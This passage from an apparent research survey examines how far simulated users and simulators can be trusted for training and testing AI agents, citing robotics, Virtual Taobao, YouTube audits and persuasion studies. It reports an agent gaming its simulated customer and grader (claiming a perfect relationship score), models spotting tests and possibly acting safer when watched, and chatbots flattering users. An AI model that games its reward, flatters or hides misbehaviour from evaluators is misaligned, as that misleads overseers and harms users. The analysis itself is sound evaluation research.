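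Better predictions do not guarantee better policies either. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied a simulator made from a neural network that predicts a four-legged robot's next state. He fine-tuned 18 copies on new data, and all of them predicted that data better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 of the 18 produced policies that failed to walk, while the original produced policies that walked. Singh tested the policies in a second simulator he had built by hand, not on a real robot. In a secondary test, he ran a policy already known to walk inside each learned simulator. How well it walked there was a good guide to which simulators would produce working policies.

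### Learning where a simulator can be trusted

The transferability approach of Koos, Mouret and Doncieux leaves the simulator as it is and learns which of its results to trust. They used a four-legged robot with two parameters controlling its gait. When they optimized the gait in simulation alone, the best solutions averaged 1,294 millimeters in ten seconds in the simulator but only 411 on the real robot. The simulator modeled slipping feet and unstable gaits poorly.

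Because there were only two numbers to vary, the researchers could map the possibilities with 5,500 trials in simulation and another 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four main peaks and the real one seemed to have only one. The two maps agreed in a small area, where many gaits covered more than 900 millimeters in both. The approach looks for such an area with only about ten real trials:

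1. A search starts with 40 candidate gaits and improves them in simulation over 200 rounds.
2. Every 20 rounds, the researchers run the candidate that differs most from the others on the robot and measure how far its real path departs from the simulated one.
3. A statistical model uses these trials to predict the mismatch for untested gaits. It goes by the distance the simulated robot covers, its average height and its final heading.
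4. The search favors gaits that both travel far in simulation and have a small predicted mismatch. At the end, the researchers take the fastest gait that meets a minimum standard for transferability.

Predicting where simulation and reality will differ can be much easier than predicting how a robot will move. If the simulator sometimes throws robots into the air when they hit the ground, a height limit is enough to flag the false results. The gaits found this way performed similarly in simulation and in reality, and they carried the real robot farther than those from any other method compared, including one that used 20 trials on the robot and no simulator. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that one solution covered 1.19 meters in simulation and 1.09 in reality.

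The best possible gait covered about 1,500 millimeters, so the method gave up some speed for reliability. That tradeoff makes sense for someone who needs a robot to walk, but in a search for manipulative strategies the method would share a weakness with pessimism. The search would miss strategies that the simulator underrates, because they have both a low score and a large mismatch. It is also unclear whether any of these remedies suits simulated people, since no one has equations for human traits such as a customer's patience.

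### Virtual Taobao

Recommendation systems learn from records of what people clicked or bought, and those records depend on what an earlier system showed them. Suppose a shop has shown cameras only to people who searched for them. A simulator fitted to its records may predict that cameras will sell well to anyone who sees them. A recommender trained on the simulated customers would then show cameras to everybody and do very well in simulation but poorly in the shop.

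Researchers faced a version of this problem when they wanted to use reinforcement learning to train product search on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. For *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) first ran a random search policy on a small part of the live site and collected about 400 million records. Random results make the camera problem less likely, because what customers see no longer depends on what an earlier system predicted they wanted.

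The researchers built two models from these records. The first generates customers, each with certain characteristics and a search request. The second determines whether a customer buys something, turns the page or leaves. They trained the second model using another neural network, whose task is to distinguish simulated shopping sessions from real ones. The simulated customers get a higher reward when they are harder to tell apart from real ones. The training also varies the search engine's behavior, so that the customers learn to respond to more than one engine.

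A strong learning algorithm could still overfit to this simulator and do well with virtual customers but badly with real ones. The simulator was more accurate for search policies that resembled the old one, but a policy that stays close to the old one can't improve on it much. The researchers compromised with a penalty on unusual actions. In Virtual Taobao, an action is a list of numbers that determines how the engine ranks products, and in the records these numbers were mostly small. The reward r for an action a therefore becomes

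r′ = r / (1 + ρ × max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

where ‖a‖ is the overall size of the numbers, μ is the size above which the penalty starts, and ρ is its strength. With the values in the study, ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, an action of size 1.01 earns half its normal reward.

The researchers then tested the policies on real shoppers. The policy trained with the penalty always sold more than the one trained without it. It also did better than two policies trained directly on the records, without a simulator. Customers bought something on 10.1% of its pages, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for the other two, and revenue rose by more than 2%. So a simulator with known errors was good enough to improve a real system, once the penalty kept the policy from straying too far from the data.

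However, the live test provides little evidence about manipulation. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes Virtual Taobao because what the engine shows has no effect on what the simulated customer does in the next round. Such a simulator could not reveal whether a recommender gradually changes people's tastes, an effect other researchers have simulated.

### Simulated viewers on YouTube

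Audits of YouTube test a real recommendation system with simulated users. Critics had suggested that YouTube's recommendations lead people toward extreme political videos. To investigate, researchers program automated accounts, called sock puppets, to watch videos and record what YouTube suggests. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), each account first watched videos of one political leaning. The researchers then recorded its homepage and followed the "up next" videos to see whether the recommendations became more biased or more radical.

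Several audits of this kind found that following the recommendations led to increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) point out that studies of real viewers' browsing records found a different pattern. People often came to extreme videos from other websites, and such videos were uncommon in long sessions driven by recommendations. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call this the amplification paradox: if the algorithm favors extreme content, why does it not drive people to watch it?

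They base their explanation on a small simulation of their own, with 600 users and 600 videos on five topics from far left to far right. The far-right and far-left videos appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender suggests videos that similar users have watched. In the first experiment, users pick at random from the suggestions, much as an automated account does. Wherever they start, they see more and more extreme videos. For users who start with one far-right video, the far-right share of the suggestions rises from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps.

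In the second experiment, users are more likely to pick videos that they value. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues find that, on average, these users watch less extreme content with the recommender than they would if they chose from the whole catalog without one. The same system therefore seems to promote extreme videos or hold them back, depending on how the simulated users choose. The researchers present this only as a possible explanation. They tried a single set of parameters, and their simulated users' tastes never change, so the simulation leaves out the process by which a recommender might radicalize someone.

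*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used automated accounts based on real people. The researchers argue that neither earlier method could settle the question, because audits do not show what a person would have watched without the recommendations, and browsing records do not show which recommendations the person ignored.

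The researchers chose the viewing histories of 125 users from a panel of 87,988 Americans. Of these users, 32 had centrist habits and 93 had far-right habits. For each user, four accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three each followed a simple rule: take the first video in the sidebar, pick at random from the sidebar, or pick at random from the homepage. With repetitions, this made 1,304 sequences of 120 videos.

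On average, accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by accounts that followed the real person. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions nearly vanished from the sidebar within 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage, especially after a long far-right history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

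This is better evidence about real viewers than an audit with invented histories, but the real person's later viewing was also partly a response to YouTube's suggestions. If someone clicks on the most inflammatory of 20 suggestions, the method counts the extra partisanship as preference. An account programmed to take the first video or a random one isn't drawn to inflammatory videos in this way. If that attraction is a susceptibility and not a considered preference, these accounts lack the weakness that a manipulative recommender would exploit.

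A related test on other platforms also found no general push toward sensitive content. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compares recommendations with real users' histories in two datasets, one from the fan-fiction archive AO3. The personalized recommender suggested a smaller share of works with content warnings than users had in their histories. A list of the most popular works amplified warnings for blood and gore the most. The test used only past records, so it can't show how people would have reacted to the suggestions.

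Auditors can answer part of the criticism. A more recent audit, *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), studied YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Accounts with no history started from a random news video, let autoplay choose the next four, and recorded 20 recommendations at each step. The researchers present autoplay as a model of passive viewing and describe the audit as a way to observe the algorithm's output, not as an experiment on people. For that purpose, an account that never chooses is a fair stand-in for someone who leaves autoplay running. It becomes misleading when researchers use it to predict what people who choose their own videos will end up watching. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues likewise accept audits of single responses, such as whether a system misclassifies a photograph, but object when the outcome depends on a person's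 repeated choices.

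## Why simulated people are harder to check than simulated physics

When Kadian and colleagues saw virtual robots sliding along walls, they knew what was wrong, because a real robot stops when it hits a wall. They could correct the simulator and repeat every run on the real robot. Researchers who suspect that a simulated customer gives in too easily to guilt trips often can't correct the simulation or repeat every conversation with a real customer.

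### No agreed equations

Physics simulators approximate known laws, so engineers usually know how to improve them. Karl Sims's twitching swimmers gained energy from errors in a calculation that moved in small time steps, and smaller steps would have reduced those errors. But no known law predicts how many questions a customer will tolerate before losing patience. Developers can have a larger language model play the customer, but a larger model isn't reliably more accurate. In the customer-service comparison by Zhou and colleagues, more capable models did not consistently behave more like people, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Suh and colleagues found that a larger role-playing simulator did not produce a better assistant, although a larger fine-tuned one did.

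### People react to being influenced

The friction of a floor stays the same however often a robot takes advantage of it, but people learn. The economist Robert Lucas made this point about government policy in 1976. In past data, unemployment had often been lower when inflation was higher, so a government might raise inflation to create jobs. But workers and businesses would come to expect higher prices and plan for them, and the extra jobs would disappear. According to the Lucas critique, a pattern in past data may not hold once a policy relies on it, because people's behavior depends on the policy.

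Suppose a chatbot occasionally tells departing customers that a discount expires tonight, and 30% of them stay. A simulator fitted to records of these conversations may keep predicting 30% even if the chatbot makes the offer to everyone every month, whereas real customers would learn that the discount always comes back. The simulator can also underestimate the chatbot's influence, because a chatbot that someone has trusted for months may sway them more than records of first conversations suggest.

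People may also push back when someone seems to be restricting their freedom to choose, an urge called psychological reactance. A customer who hears the same plea four times may cancel out of annoyance.

The closest evidence on simulators concerns ordinary disagreement. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's position, and had language models write the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each. Luna's pushback depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a user's mistaken claim, Luna objected 58% of the time, sometimes correcting the claim it was supposed to hold, while real users objected 12% of the time.

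Two Claude models distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as much as people did, but they pushed back far more often overall. Language models labeled the replies, so the exact rates are uncertain. A simulated user that checks facts instead of defending a position could mislead researchers, because it might reject an invented statistic that fools people and tolerate nagging that would drive them away.

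### People differ, and the vulnerable may be few

Two robots of the same make differ slightly, in ways an engineer can measure. People differ much more, and simulators reproduce those differences poorly. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues had 530 people from 52 countries talk with four chatbot models and rank them. GPT-4o then played each person from a profile. These simulated twins held their own conversations and chose the same favorite as their human counterparts 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The twins also resembled one another far more than the people did. This difference was largest in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where the people varied most.

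*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) reports a related failure. Simulated customers don't lose interest when they stand in for the particular people who really do, so the study concludes that the problem is not simply that they are too nice across the board.

An average can hide a small vulnerable group even in an experiment with real people. Suppose a tactic raises the share of customers who stay from 20% to 21%. Researchers would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level. A simulator can easily supply that many customers, but if none of them has the weakness the tactic exploits, adding more won't reveal it.

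### A person cannot start again

In the Habitat study, each model made each trip three times from the same starting point. Researchers can't reset a person this way, so after flattering someone, they can't see what that person would have done without the flattery. They instead assign people to groups at random, which shows the average effect but not whose decision changed.

Starting two conversations with the same description of a user may not solve this problem, because the language model may fill in the rest of the person differently each time, as *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows. In its example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks with one of two health coaches. If the coach uses technical language, the model may play a serious athlete, and if the coach speaks in general terms, someone less active. A difference in satisfaction could then come from the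 change of person rather than the coaching.

This drift can make a simulation show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose flattery has no effect on anyone, and 60% of agreeable customers and 20% of stubborn ones stay whatever the chatbot says. With a neutral chatbot, the model plays an agreeable customer half the time, so 40% stay. With a flattering chatbot, it plays one 80% of the time, so 52% stay, and flattery seems to have kept 12 more customers in every hundred. Drift in the other direction could hide a real effect.

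Lin and colleagues tested for drift by asking simulated users about things the conversation could not have changed, such as their race and citizenship. The answers often differed between the two versions of an experiment. Adding general details to the users' descriptions, such as income and education, at first made the drift worse in several models. Details closely related to the experiment usually reduced it.

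### The outcome is hard to measure

You can check whether a robot stopped within 20 centimeters of its goal by measuring the distance. But when a customer decides to stay, the company's records show the same decision whether the customer learned that the yearly plan is cheaper, found an honest argument persuasive, or fell for an invented deadline.

People's own reports are not a firm standard either. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues ranked and rated four models after talking with them, and their rankings and ratings agreed on a favorite only 69% of the time. A simulator can therefore disagree with a person partly because the person's answers are inconsistent. Participants also tended to prefer more sycophantic replies, but their preference at the time doesn't show whether the replies did them any good. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, an automatic check of whether the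 task had ended correctly was largely unrelated to how people judged the service.

### Collecting the missing data may do harm

Engineers can check a simulated collision by driving a real robot into a wall, but checking how simulated people respond to guilt trips would mean using guilt trips on real people, which could harm them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dilemma at OpenAI, where letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms that the test is meant to forecast.

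They avoided this by taking real ChatGPT conversations, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having a newer model write the next reply. For misbehaviors whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But because each test stops before the user responds, it can show how often a chatbot would try a guilt trip but not whether the guilt trip would work.

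### Shared quirks

A chatbot and its simulated user are often language models trained on much the same text, and sometimes the same model. A phrase that the chatbot tends to write may therefore also tend to persuade the simulated user. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes how models playing users drift back toward acting like assistants, which is one likely source of such quirks.

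Different models can share many errors. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models from four families answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and compared the results with real surveys. 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six. Researchers who trust a result because six simulators agree on it would miss these shared errors.

It is less clear how much a policy gains from a simulator of its own model family. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, normally uses Claude as both simulated user and judge. When GPT-5.4 filled both roles instead, its own score fell by 13.1 points while the other two models' scores fell by 25.0 on average, so it seems to have benefited. But when Gemini filled both roles, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell slightly more than the others' did. Claude came first every time. The comparison covers only three models, none of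 which had trained against these simulators.

Training can fit a policy more closely to its simulator. In Suh and colleagues' main comparison, all the assistants and simulators came from one model family, Qwen2.5. Assistants trained with a role-playing simulator did much worse when paired with the fine-tuned one. A difference in model family can't explain that failure, but we can't tell from the study how much the shared family contributed to it.

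### When the policy recognizes a simulated user

A chatbot may also recognize that its user is simulated and behave differently. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a follow-up to a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute, explains how this can bias results in either direction. A model that treats the situation as unreal may do things it would not do to real people, causing a false alarm. If it realizes that its conduct is being tested, it may hold back and appear safer than it is. In the follow-up's simulations, most of the models considered, in a majority of their runs, whether online services were simulated.

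Models are often good at spotting tests when asked. In the study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. But it relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions, so we can't infer much about simulated users from this result.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured the realism of transcripts from Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the user and simulates the surroundings of the model under test. When shown a Petri transcript and a real one, the tested models judged the Petri transcript more realistic only 1% to 14% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they couldn't tell them apart. This rose to between 6% and 26% when the simulator revised its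 messages using feedback from the tested model.

More natural wording does not necessarily make a simulated conversation harder to spot. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes tests for sycophancy in which a language model imitated real users' opening messages. A judge model then mistook the simulated opening for the real one 47% of the time, up from 23%, but whole conversations were as easy to spot as before. The judge often flagged user stories that unfolded too neatly. It also flagged harmful situations in real conversations as suspicious, which is a problem for research on manipulation.

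Some simulations are hard to tell from the real thing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that models were close to chance at telling simulated coding work from real work, although they still recognized scenarios that tested for sabotage. In *TRACER* (2026), human judges picked out general-purpose models playing users over 98% of the time, but could only guess with a simulator trained to play users. However, a simulator that sounds like a person won't necessarily react as a person would.

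Evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made their audits more realistic, concerning behavior increased in three models and decreased in GPT-5.5. Two Claude models became more likely to give in to a sympathetic user who objected once. But the realistic audits were also subtler and more gradual, so test recognition may not explain the changes. Researchers in an Anthropic fellowship program raised the realism of another set of audits from 4.6% to 32.8% without significantly changing how often the model exploited flaws in its task's scoring. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which altering models' awareness of being tested had effects that varied in size and direction. Adding or removing explicit remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers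 of openly available models.

A policy can treat simulated users differently from people without recognizing that they are simulated. Kirk and colleagues' chatbots were more sycophantic with the simulated twins than with people, partly because the twins conversed differently. In conversations with people, more flattery from either side tended to bring more from the other, so it built up. But when a simulated user became more flattering, the chatbot's next reply tended to be less flattering. A long simulated conversation could therefore fail to reproduce an escalation that happens with people.

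Differences between simulated and real users could matter more during training. A policy rewarded only by simulated users might learn to manipulate anyone who writes like a simulated user. Real users write differently and might never trigger this behavior, in which case the manipulation seen in simulation would be a false alarm.

### Robotics remedies applied to people

Adding noise to a simulation's unreliable effects, so that a policy can't exploit them, is harder with simulated people than with simulated physics because designers rarely know which of a simulated customer's reactions are wrong. Adding noise to the customer's response to guilt trips may also make training drop a tactic that works on real people.

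Domain randomization works only if the randomized range includes how real people behave. If simulated customers give up after 5 to 20 questions but many real customers give up after 3, sampling more simulated customers won't reveal this. Suh and colleagues tried a version of domain randomization by giving a role-playing simulator randomly chosen personality traits, such as impatience. On a set of real users' tasks, the assistant trained with this simulator met 57.7% of the requirements, compared with 53.6% for one trained with plain role-playing and 61.5% for one trained with a simulator fine-tuned on data from people.

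Correcting the simulator with real data would require testing the harmful behavior on real people, and data on milder behavior may not be a substitute. Zerhoudi measured the simulators' average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from their answers for five others, which reduced the typical error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Using corrections from unrelated questions raised it to 24.6. Similarly, Huang found that examples of real replies brought Luna's overall rate of pushback closer to people's but did not make Luna more sensitive to being challenged. Even the right data can go out of date as people learn.

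The transferability approach needed only about ten trials on a robot. Testing a single strategy on people would require a whole group, because individuals differ, and many of the strategies worth testing would be manipulative. Virtual Taobao's penalty on unusual actions requires no such trials, but it steers the search away from untried tactics.

### The case for simulated people

This comparison may make physics seem easier to simulate than it is. Contact and friction are also hard to model, and the four-legged robot's gaits from simulation performed far worse in reality. Engineers still get useful results from such simulators.

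Human behavior can also be regular in narrow tasks. Kirk and colleagues' simulated twins predicted individuals poorly, but the overall strength of their preferences for the four models correlated with people's at 0.98 to 0.99. Sycophancy also raised a model's chance of ranking first by about the same amount among the twins and real people.

A simulator only needs to rank strategies correctly, and some errors do not affect the ranking. The simulated twins that held their own conversations chose the first model on the list 45% of the time and the last only 7%, but because the researchers shuffled the order, this bias did not favor any model. About two thirds of the error Zerhoudi's simulators shared was the same in every country, so it canceled out when he compared countries.

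But the errors only partly cancelled. They averaged 16.6 percentage points for differences between countries and 19.9 for single countries. They also varied from question to question, so they would not cancel in the same way between two questions. Comparing two tactics is more like comparing two questions than comparing two countries. A simulator that overestimates how well guilt trips work on every group of customers may correctly show which group is more susceptible, yet still rank guilt trips too high against other tactics.

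The simulated twins also ranked four finished models, none of which had been trained to score well with them. Simulation is easiest to defend when a task is short, its outcome can be counted, and researchers can safely repeat it with people, such as choosing between two subscription plans. None of these conditions holds when a chatbot exploits someone's loneliness over several months.

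## Weaknesses that simulated users have and people lack

Direct exploitation and general over-compliance both cause false alarms. In direct exploitation, training discovers a specific response that people would not give and steers the policy toward it. For example, a chatbot may find a phrase that happens to make the particular language model simulating a customer agree to keep a subscription. In general over-compliance, the simulated customer agrees to almost anything, whatever the policy does, so no training is needed to get the same result.

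When a simulated user's over-compliance helps every strategy equally, it doesn't change their ranking, at least until success rates approach 100%. An exploitable response can change the ranking because it makes one strategy succeed more often than the rest. If a policy succeeds too often before training, that suggests over-compliance. If its success grows during training and then disappears with a different simulator, exploitation is more likely.

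### An agent that learned its simulator's habits

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a problem they call user-simulator hacking. They trained customer-service agents to handle requests, such as booking a business trip, by updating a database. A language model played the customer, and a separate program graded the agent by comparing the database with the correct final version. The agent could still exploit the simulated customer's habits, for example by phrasing questions in a way that drew out extra hints.

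The experiment varied the simulator's temperature, a setting that controls how predictable a language model is. The model gives every possible next word a probability, raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It then draws a word at random using these new probabilities. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while T = 0.1 raises each to the tenth power, which greatly favors the most likely word. If a simulated customer would answer "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time at T = 1, it answers "yes" 98% of the time at T = 0.1, so an agent can rely on what was only a slight preference.

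Zeng and colleagues trained two agents, both starting from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, at a temperature of 0.1 for one agent and 1 for the other. During training, the researchers tested the agents on a customer-service benchmark, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer.

The agent with the predictable customer earned more reward and learned faster. It also kept doing well in tests with DeepSeek-V3.2. But with GPT-4.1, its score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 of the 1,000 training steps and then fell sharply. The other agent held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the first. Zeng and colleagues present these results as curves, without exact scores.

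The higher reward on its own proves little, because a predictable customer may be easier to serve. The later decline with GPT-4.1 is better evidence, since the same agent was still succeeding with DeepSeek-V3.2. But Zeng and colleagues do not identify any trick that the agent used. It may have learned to extract hints, or it may have adapted to one narrow way of talking. The gains did not transfer to GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 is also a simulator, so the experiment does not show how people would have responded.

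A higher temperature makes the customer's replies more varied, but it doesn't remove strong habits. A customer that says "yes" 98% of the time at T = 1 is still easy to exploit. The main LOGIGEN agent, trained at T = 1, raised the success rate on the benchmark from 40.7% to 79.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in that test too, so some of the improvement could be specific to DeepSeek-V3.2.

*OdysSim* (2026) describes a more blatant trick. The project trained models to imitate people, partly through role-played social situations that a language model graded. One model learned to claim in the dialogue that its relationship score should be perfect. A detector found this kind of behavior in 20% to 25% of cases, and a penalty reduced the rate to almost zero. When another grader subtracted points for mistakes, the model switched to replies such as "I'm fine", which contain little to mark wrong.

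The model fooled the grader reading the conversation, not the other character in it, by announcing that their friendship deserved full marks. Few people would feel closer to a friend who said that. In manipulation research, however, one language model may both play the user and supply the score. The penalty for such tricks works only when the detector recognizes them.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that some simulated users comply too readily and agree with an assistant's errors, so the assistant can learn to win their approval without solving the problem.

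### Customers who are too easy to serve

Zhou and colleagues did not train the agent against the simulators in their customer-service study, so the study measures over-compliance without exploitation. The 451 people received the same instructions as the 31 simulators, such as to exchange a luggage set for a red one, and dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

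The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by giving complete information early and in full sentences. In one task, a person returning an air purifier answered a request for name and ZIP code with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, needed three. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. Polite words appeared in 49% of GPT-4o's messages and 15% of people's.

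Simulated customers also reacted differently when something went wrong. In an airline task, a person faced with the wrong booking refused the agent's changes and twice wrote "Wrong reservation". When the agent told GPT-4o, which was playing the customer, that a booking was for a different trip, GPT-4o apologized and asked the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway. Across all tasks, GPT-4o suggested a different approach in 19% of its messages, compared with 8% for people.

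Zhou and colleagues combine such differences into the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of the scores concern behavior. For each type of behavior, the researchers compare the simulator's rate, M, with the people's rate, H:

200 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Equal rates score 100. GPT-4o's 1% of short messages against people's 29% scores 7, and its 49% of polite messages against 15% scores 48. The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeds with the simulator and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators:

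| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People compared with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Sharing information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Asking for clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reacting to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

The index does not show the direction of an error. A simulator that pushes back half as often as people and one that pushes back twice as often both score 67 on that measure. The first is likely to make a pushy chatbot look more harmful than it is, and the second to make it look safer, so researchers who study manipulation need the underlying rates.

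The score for reacting to errors is also rough, because it counts emotional words, accusations and changes of approach in all of a customer's messages, not only those that follow an agent's mistake. The simulator from *OdysSim* later scored 93.2 on it, almost the same as people, but it could still give in under less pressure than a person would.

When GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like by 55% of the scale and gave higher scores for willingness to use it again. But its scores for whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's. Training on such ratings could therefore reward a chatbot too much for its manner and slightly too little for its results.

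Telling the simulator to be more difficult did not solve the problem. In a small test, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Newer general-purpose models do not seem to have fixed the problem either. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. It reports 63.6% with human customers, the same figure that Zhou and colleagues measured with the older GPT-5.2 agent. If *MIMESIS* reused that result, part of the gap comes from the better agent. Two small Qwen models with no special training as simulators erred in the other direction and lowered the success rate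 by about 15 points. Simulators built for the purpose came closer to the human figure, and some researchers now train agents against them.

Over-compliance also appears in conversations about feelings. *RLVER* (2025) trains chatbots on the emotional reactions of simulated users. Its default user may respond well to general encouragement even if the chatbot ignores the user's goals, while a more demanding version responds well only when the chatbot addresses them. Training with the default user could make empty encouragement look like a powerful way to influence people.

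### Persuasion that moved models but not people

The studies so far concern service and support rather than persuasion. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, tried the same environmental persuasion on people and on two kinds of language-model agents. They analyzed the answers of 1,129 American adults. A separate "simulated" agent played each of these adults, using that person's traits, and 1,200 "synthetic" agents played invented people.

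Every participant answered a questionnaire, received a message about climate change and plastic, and answered it again. The message was a fixed text, a five-round chat, or a chat that also drew on personal details. It used one of four strategies: picturing one's future self, appealing to moral norms, suggesting concrete actions, or whatever approach the chatbot chose. The questionnaire covered belief in climate change, support for climate policies, intentions, consumption, and several other outcomes.

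People barely changed, while the agents changed a great deal. After adjusting for the first questionnaire, the simulated agents' belief in climate change ended about 7.5 points higher than people's on a 100-point scale, and the synthetic agents' about 11.1 points higher. Some typical changes on other measures, as a percentage of the scale's maximum, were:

| Measure | People | Simulated agents | Synthetic agents |
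|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | +1 | +5 | +10 |
| Intentions to act | +1 | +11 | +19 |
| Sustainable consumption | +2 | +14 | +25 |
| Reported use of single-use plastic | 0 | −21 | −17 |

The last row is the clearest sign of an artifact. A short conversation can't change how much plastic someone has already used, yet the agents changed their answers about it, while people did not. Doudkin and colleagues attribute this to the agents' bias toward socially desirable answers. If an agent changes its account of the past to suit the message, a change in its stated intentions is also weak evidence of persuasion.

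Basing the agents on real people usually reduced the exaggeration but did not remove it. The agents' results also did not reliably predict which strategy would work best with people. For belief in climate change, the strategies' average results with synthetic agents correlated at −0.89 with their average results with people. But there were only four strategies, and their results with people barely differed, so this correlation could easily be due to chance.

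The study doesn't show direct exploitation, because no policy was trained against the agents. But the researchers had chosen the four strategies from a list of seven after 15,000 trial runs with synthetic agents, which favors strategies those agents overrate. Choosing among seven options can't explain effects this large, though. The agents seem to comply too readily in general.

The near-zero effect on people may also be specific to this experiment. The conversations were short, and many participants may already have held firm views. Doudkin and colleagues note that other chatbots have changed people's beliefs and behavior. The study also lacked a group that received no message, so it can't separate the agents' reaction to persuasion from a tendency to give greener answers the second time.

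### Arguments that models find too convincing

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared how people and models respond to individual arguments. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight language models then played the poster and decided separately for each reply whether it had changed their view.

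The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted too many replies, including 84% of those that had worked on people and 75% of those that had not. GLM-4.7 accepted too few, at 38% and 27% respectively. A chatbot could therefore appear highly persuasive or fairly harmless depending on which model played the user, although neither model was good at predicting which arguments would work on people.

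Some cues had too much influence on the models. They tended to accept replies that reused words from the original post, whereas people were more often persuaded by replies that brought in something new. They also gave up a view more readily if the post used "I" and "my" often, which made no detectable difference with people. And they gave too much weight to credibility, such as personal expertise or a respected source. Among replies that combined credibility with reasoning and emotion, 57% had changed the poster's mind, but the models accepted 66% on average. (Purely emotional appeals, by contrast, moved the models less than people.)

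Lists and bullet points are a doubtful case. They accompanied success about equally often for people and for models. Only the result for the models was statistically significant, but the eight models together supplied many more judgments than the people did.

A chatbot trained against such models might learn to repeat the customer's own words and mention its expertise at every opportunity. Repeating the customer's words would probably be a false alarm. Claims of expertise are harder to classify, because credibility also helps persuade people when it accompanies other appeals. These claims may work on both simulated users and people, but to different degrees.

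Playing the poster made the models more compliant. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers instead, all eight accepted fewer replies. The share of failed replies that Gemini accepted fell from 75% to 17%. One possible reason is that in the role-play the argument appears where a model normally sees a user's request, and training has taught it to accommodate users. As observers, the models were not more accurate overall, because they also rejected many more replies that had worked.

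The forum is an imperfect standard. A poster may have been persuaded later in the discussion, in which case a reply that the researchers counted as a failure had some effect. The study also covers only single replies, whereas a chatbot could apply repeated pressure over a long conversation.
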